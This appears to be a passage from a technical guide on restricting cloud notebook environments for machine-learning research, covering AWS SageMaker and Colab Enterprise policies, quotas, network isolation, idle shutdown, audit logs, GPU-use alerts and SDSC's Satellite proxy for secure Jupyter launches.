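| restrictVpcNetworks | Only approved networks | Using any route those networks have |

Google marks all eight as "required" in its recommended configuration, but it documents looser defaults for five of them. By default, users can have root access, use a terminal, download files, choose any network, and reach the notebook from public addresses.

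Most of these policies only block the creation of new notebooks with the wrong setting, so an administrator who turns them on still has to find and replace older ones. None of the eight policies limits the machine type or the number of GPUs.

In Colab Enterprise, administrators can write custom rules for a runtime template's machine type, GPU type and count, idle timeout, internet access and end-user credentials, according to Google Cloud's *建立自訂組織政策限制*, the Chinese edition of its guide to custom policies. A company could therefore forbid any template that has internet access or more than one GPU. By default, a policy set on a folder also applies to every project inside it.

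The guide lists only three runtime fields that a rule can check: name, description and user. A rule about templates may therefore not cover the default runtime. An administrator could try blocking outgoing traffic with firewall rules on the project's default network, then test the result from a notebook.

### Quotas and budgets

A quota limits how many machines run at once, but not how long they run. At the prices assumed earlier, an account with a quota of one machine of each type could spend $252 a week on an A10G and about $20,000 a week on a machine with eight B200s.

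Since GPU quotas often start at or near zero, an administrator can request only the number and type of GPUs that a project needs. The researcher then has to wait whenever the project needs more. The Colab Enterprise user with the Korean speech model had a request refused automatically.

A budget normally sends an alert when spending reaches a chosen amount, but doesn't stop anything by itself. Billing figures also arrive late. If they were 12 hours behind, the B200 machine would cost another $1,440 before the alert went out. A budget is still useful for catching a forgotten machine in its first few days, and it costs the researcher nothing.

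### One identity for each project

If the administrator doesn't choose an execution role for a Studio user, the user gets the domain's role, so a whole department may share one role. AWS says that many customers also use a single role for training jobs, data processing and running finished models, and that this role often has the broadest permissions of any they use.

AWS suggests a shared role for a team that works on the same data, or separate roles for people who need different access. A narrow project role might let the notebook read one dataset and write to one results folder. A malicious package could still misuse that dataset and folder, but it couldn't delete the company's other databases.

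Such a role may still expose more than the administrator expects. In SageMaker, a policy generally can't restrict a list request to particular items. According to AWS's *API permissions reference*, for example, anyone who can list training jobs sees all of those in the account. The names alone might reveal a confidential project. The administrator can give the project its own AWS account or withhold permission to list items, though withholding it may break parts of the Studio page.

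Training jobs can also widen a notebook's access. Whoever starts a job chooses its role from those they have permission to pass on. If a notebook can pass on an administrator's role, its code can use that role's permissions by running commands in a training job. The project role should therefore be able to pass on only a narrow role made for training.

A narrow role costs the researcher some permission errors. Administrators can reduce these by granting read access to several harmless datasets at the start.

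### Root access

Removing root access protects the machine's system files and monitoring software, but the researcher can usually still install Python packages in a personal folder. Someone without root access can also run a language model or mine cryptocurrency.

The root access setting matters mainly on the older notebook instances, where root access covers the machine itself. According to AWS, a Studio notebook runs in a container and by default has no root access to the machine underneath. An administrator can also supply an image that denies users root access inside the container.

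### Packages, models and approved destinations

Some private mirrors, which are internal copies of a public package library, fetch a package from outside the first time someone requests it and store it for later requests.

A mirror that fetches any package on request gives researchers nearly the same choice of packages as before, but it passes on malicious ones. If the company approves each package first, it blocks more of these but makes researchers wait. A short approved list probably won't be enough, because researchers use so many different packages. A compromise is to follow Datadog's advice about waiting, and let the mirror fetch only packages that have been public for at least a week.

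A firewall can limit a notebook to approved sites instead of cutting off the internet. But if it permits Hugging Face so that researchers can download one model, they can download others too. Hugging Face also accepts uploads from anyone with an account, so code in the notebook could send private data there. If a project needs only one model, it is safer for the administrator to download the weights and put them in the project's storage.

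The private endpoints that connect an isolated notebook to AWS's services also need limits. An administrator can attach a policy to the file-storage endpoint that permits access only to the project's own buckets, which prevents code from copying data to an outsider's bucket. Training jobs have internet access by default, but an administrator can use the VpcSubnets and NetworkIsolation conditions to require that they use the customer's network or no network.

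Private networking can also break Studio for ordinary users. The company's firewall must allow Studio's web addresses and the continuous connections that Jupyter uses. If the execution role accepts only requests that arrive through the private endpoints, the Studio page fails in the office until the company connects the office network to its VPC. AWS documents both problems, and they probably cause some of the support requests that administrators get in the first week.

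#### A platform that leaves its notebooks online

Verily, a health-research company owned by Google's parent, has a setting on its research platform that cuts off the internet for machines running batch jobs but keeps it for notebooks, so that researchers can install packages (*Network policy*). The batch machines can still reach Google's own services and fetch software images through a mirror. Once a workspace has this setting, nobody can remove it.

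This barely inconveniences researchers, because a finished script rarely needs a new package while it is running. But anyone who can open the same dataset in a notebook can still send it out from there. Verily therefore recommends combining the policy with a separate boundary around the data and monitoring the data that leaves through notebooks. Its guide includes no figures on whether this combination has stopped any leaks.

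### Idle shutdown, time limits and disks

If an administrator turns on Studio's idle shutdown without entering a time, the time defaults to 10,080 minutes, or one week. To prevent users from changing it, the administrator has to set the default, minimum and maximum to the same number, according to AWS's *Set up idle shutdown*.

Turning on the timer does not affect applications that are already running until someone restarts them. AWS's own software images support the timer from version 2.0, but a company's custom image may need an extra component. A user who can choose any image could choose one without a working timer, so it makes sense to restrict images as well.

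In Colab Enterprise's web console, administrators can set an idle period of up to 1,440 minutes (one day), according to Google Cloud. A custom policy can forbid templates that have the idle timer turned off.

An idle timer is good at stopping forgotten machines, but the researcher loses whatever was in memory. It is much less useful against an intruder, whose miner or chatbot can run continuously.

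A maximum duration would stop those too. AWS lets a policy limit the running time of a training job, but not of a notebook started with CreateApp or CreateNotebookInstance. An administrator who wants every notebook to stop after a week has to write a program that finds and stops old ones. Setting an expiry date on the role's permissions makes the notebook's requests to AWS fail, but code already on the machine keeps running.

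A time limit can also interrupt legitimate work. If a fine-tuning run needs 30 hours and the machine stops after 24, the researcher loses everything since the last saved copy. It would be better to run the final version as a training job with its own time limit and keep the notebook for testing.

To remove saved model weights and passwords from Studio, the administrator has to delete the workspace and then separately check the user's folder on the shared file system. Researchers need to copy their results elsewhere first. If a project uses public data and a small model, resuming it after the clean-up requires little more than a second download.

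### A week with one model, one dataset and one GPU

Suppose a researcher wants to spend a week testing the 8-billion-parameter model from earlier, which fits on one A10G, on one private dataset. AWS's quick set-up gives the researcher the ready-made SageMaker policy and direct internet access, with no idle timer.

An administrator could instead set up a narrower notebook as follows:

1. The administrator downloads the model and puts it in a storage bucket beside the dataset.
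2. The project gets its own AWS account and a role that can read the model and the dataset and write to a results folder.
3. The role can start only the smallest machine with an A10G, and the account has a quota of one.
4. The Studio domain uses VPC-only mode with no NAT gateway. Its storage endpoint permits only the project's bucket, and packages come from an internal mirror.
5. The idle timer stops the machine after two hours, and the administrator deletes the workspace at the end of the week.

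The table shows what happens when code in each notebook tries various actions.

| Action | Default notebook | Narrower notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model and test it on the dataset | Works, if the role can read the dataset | Works |
| Install a package that the mirror doesn't have | Works | Fails, because there is no internet route |
| Download a second model from Hugging Face | Works | Fails, for the same reason |
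| Read another team's bucket with "sagemaker" in its name | Works, unless that bucket's own rules forbid it | Fails, because the role has no permission |
| Start a machine with eight GPUs | Works, if the account has the quota | Fails, because of the machine-type condition |
| Start a training job on other machines | Works, within the quota | Fails, because the role has no permission |
| Send the dataset to an outside website | Works | Fails, because there is no internet route |
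| Copy the dataset to an outsider's bucket with the outsider's credentials | Works | Fails, because of the endpoint policy |
| Keep the GPU busy with unrelated calculations | Works | Works |
| Retrain the model to refuse fewer requests | Works | Works |

The narrower notebook can do everything the researcher originally asked for. If the researcher works five eight-hour days and leaves the machine on each evening, the timer limits its running time to 50 hours, which costs $75 instead of the $252 it would cost to run all week.

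The last two rows show that permissions can't control what the GPU calculates. Even if the notebook has no internet access, the researcher can display private records in the browser and copy them by hand.

Without a connection, the researcher also loses some useful tools, such as a coding assistant whose model runs on another company's servers. The administrator could restore the assistant by adding a private endpoint for Amazon Bedrock, but this would give code one more place to send data. If the first model is unsuitable, the researcher has to ask the administrator for another.

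For a one-week project, this preparation may take more of the administrator's time than the work justifies. It is more practical if a company reuses the same settings and changes only the dataset, model and machine type. If the data is public, the role, quota and idle timer would prevent most of the expensive mistakes, and the researcher could keep the internet connection.

### What the logs record

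A control-plane log entry normally shows which identity made a request, when, from what address, and whether the provider allowed it. In the example, AWS's log would show the researcher requesting a sign-in link and starting an A10G machine. It would also show a refused request for eight GPUs, which is worth investigating in a project that needs only one.

The log wouldn't contain the code in the cells, the terminal commands, the prompts or the model's answers. Loading the weights into the GPU and retraining the model happen inside the machine, so neither requires a control-plane request.

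Other logs fill some of the gaps. AWS and Google can record each time someone reads a stored file, but for most storage the customer has to turn this on and pay for it. This record would show that the notebook read the dataset, but not what it did with the contents. Flow logs would show a large transfer to an outside address if the traffic passes through the customer's network.

All these records are more useful if each person has their own role. If ten people share a role, an investigator may have to compare sign-in times to work out who was using it. Even with separate roles, the investigator can't tell from the log whether an action came from the researcher or from an agent or malicious package using the same identity.

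A company could also record the code that the kernel receives. This would help after an incident, but the record could contain passwords and private data, and researchers may reasonably object to an employer keeping every failed experiment. The record would also be incomplete, because a single line can download and start a large program whose actions don't appear in it.

### Constant GPU use as a warning sign

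In Adobe's logs, 90% of notebook sessions used their GPUs at most 31% of the time. An administrator could set an alert for any session above 31%. If 1,000 sessions followed Adobe's pattern and an intruder controlled one of them, the alert would flag about 100 sessions, about 99 of them falsely.

Adobe's cluster probably had about 60 tasks a day that ran for more than three hours, so looking only for long tasks doesn't solve the problem. Many were probably training runs, which people routinely leave going overnight. Legitimate fine-tuning and an intruder's fine-tuning can keep a GPU equally busy and use the same amount of memory.

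The alert would also miss some misuse. For example, a private chatbot running on the A10G might write one 500-token answer a minute. At 30 tokens per second, each answer takes about 17 seconds, so the GPU is busy 28% of the time and stays below the limit. The alert would also have missed AMBERSQUID, whose notebook instances had no GPUs.

GPU use is more informative alongside other records, such as network traffic. A training run mostly reads data and occasionally saves copies of the model, while a chatbot for outsiders constantly exchanges messages with them. Constant GPU use with steady outside traffic is therefore worth investigating, especially in a project that has no reason to serve anyone. The quickest check may be to ask the researcher, since a false alarm then takes only one message to resolve.

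### The San Diego Supercomputer Center's notebooks

The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), at the University of California, runs notebooks as batch jobs on its clusters, much as the Minnesota institute does. Its users had been starting Jupyter from the command line over unencrypted connections, often on shared login machines. An eavesdropper could steal a notebook's address and password and then control the user's account. In its slide notes for a JupyterHub (2021) meeting, SDSC called this a "plain-text back door into the cluster".

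The centre first taught people to encrypt the connection themselves. Thomas, Kandes and colleagues (2025), in *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks*, report that users faced with a difficult manual step kept doing the easy, insecure thing. SDSC therefore built Satellite, a service that sits between the browser and the notebook, and a script that does the set-up:

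1. The user runs one command, and the script obtains a token and a unique web address from Satellite.
2. The script submits a batch job that will start the notebook server.
3. When the job reaches the front of the queue, it sends the token back to Satellite from inside the cluster.
4. Satellite connects the web address to the notebook, and the user opens it in a browser over an encrypted connection.
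5. Satellite removes the connection after a set time, which can't exceed the cluster's time limit for batch jobs.

A newer launch tool, SDSC's *galyleo*, follows the same pattern. Every notebook has a job identifier, a hardware request and an end time, which gives SDSC a limit on duration that AWS's notebook policies lack. *Launching Jupyter Notebooks on Expanse* (Thomas, 2021) shows that users also have an allocation of computing time for their project and can check how much is left before they start.

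In return, users have to wait in the queue. At first they couldn't tell a long wait from a failed job, and SDSC later added job information to the waiting page. The design also leaves some risks. As in Minnesota, the code that the user types later doesn't pass through the scheduler, and it runs with the user's own account. Traffic between Satellite and the notebook is unencrypted inside the cluster, which Thomas and colleagues accept because users' files already cross the same internal network unencrypted.

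SDSC's experience offers some evidence that people will use a safer notebook if it is easy to start. Over 60 participants at its 2020 summer school launched notebooks with the script. Thomas and colleagues say that Satellite has been in production since that autumn, although an SDSC guide still online in April 2026 describes it as a prototype. They give no count of insecure notebooks before and after, and they list usage metrics as future work.
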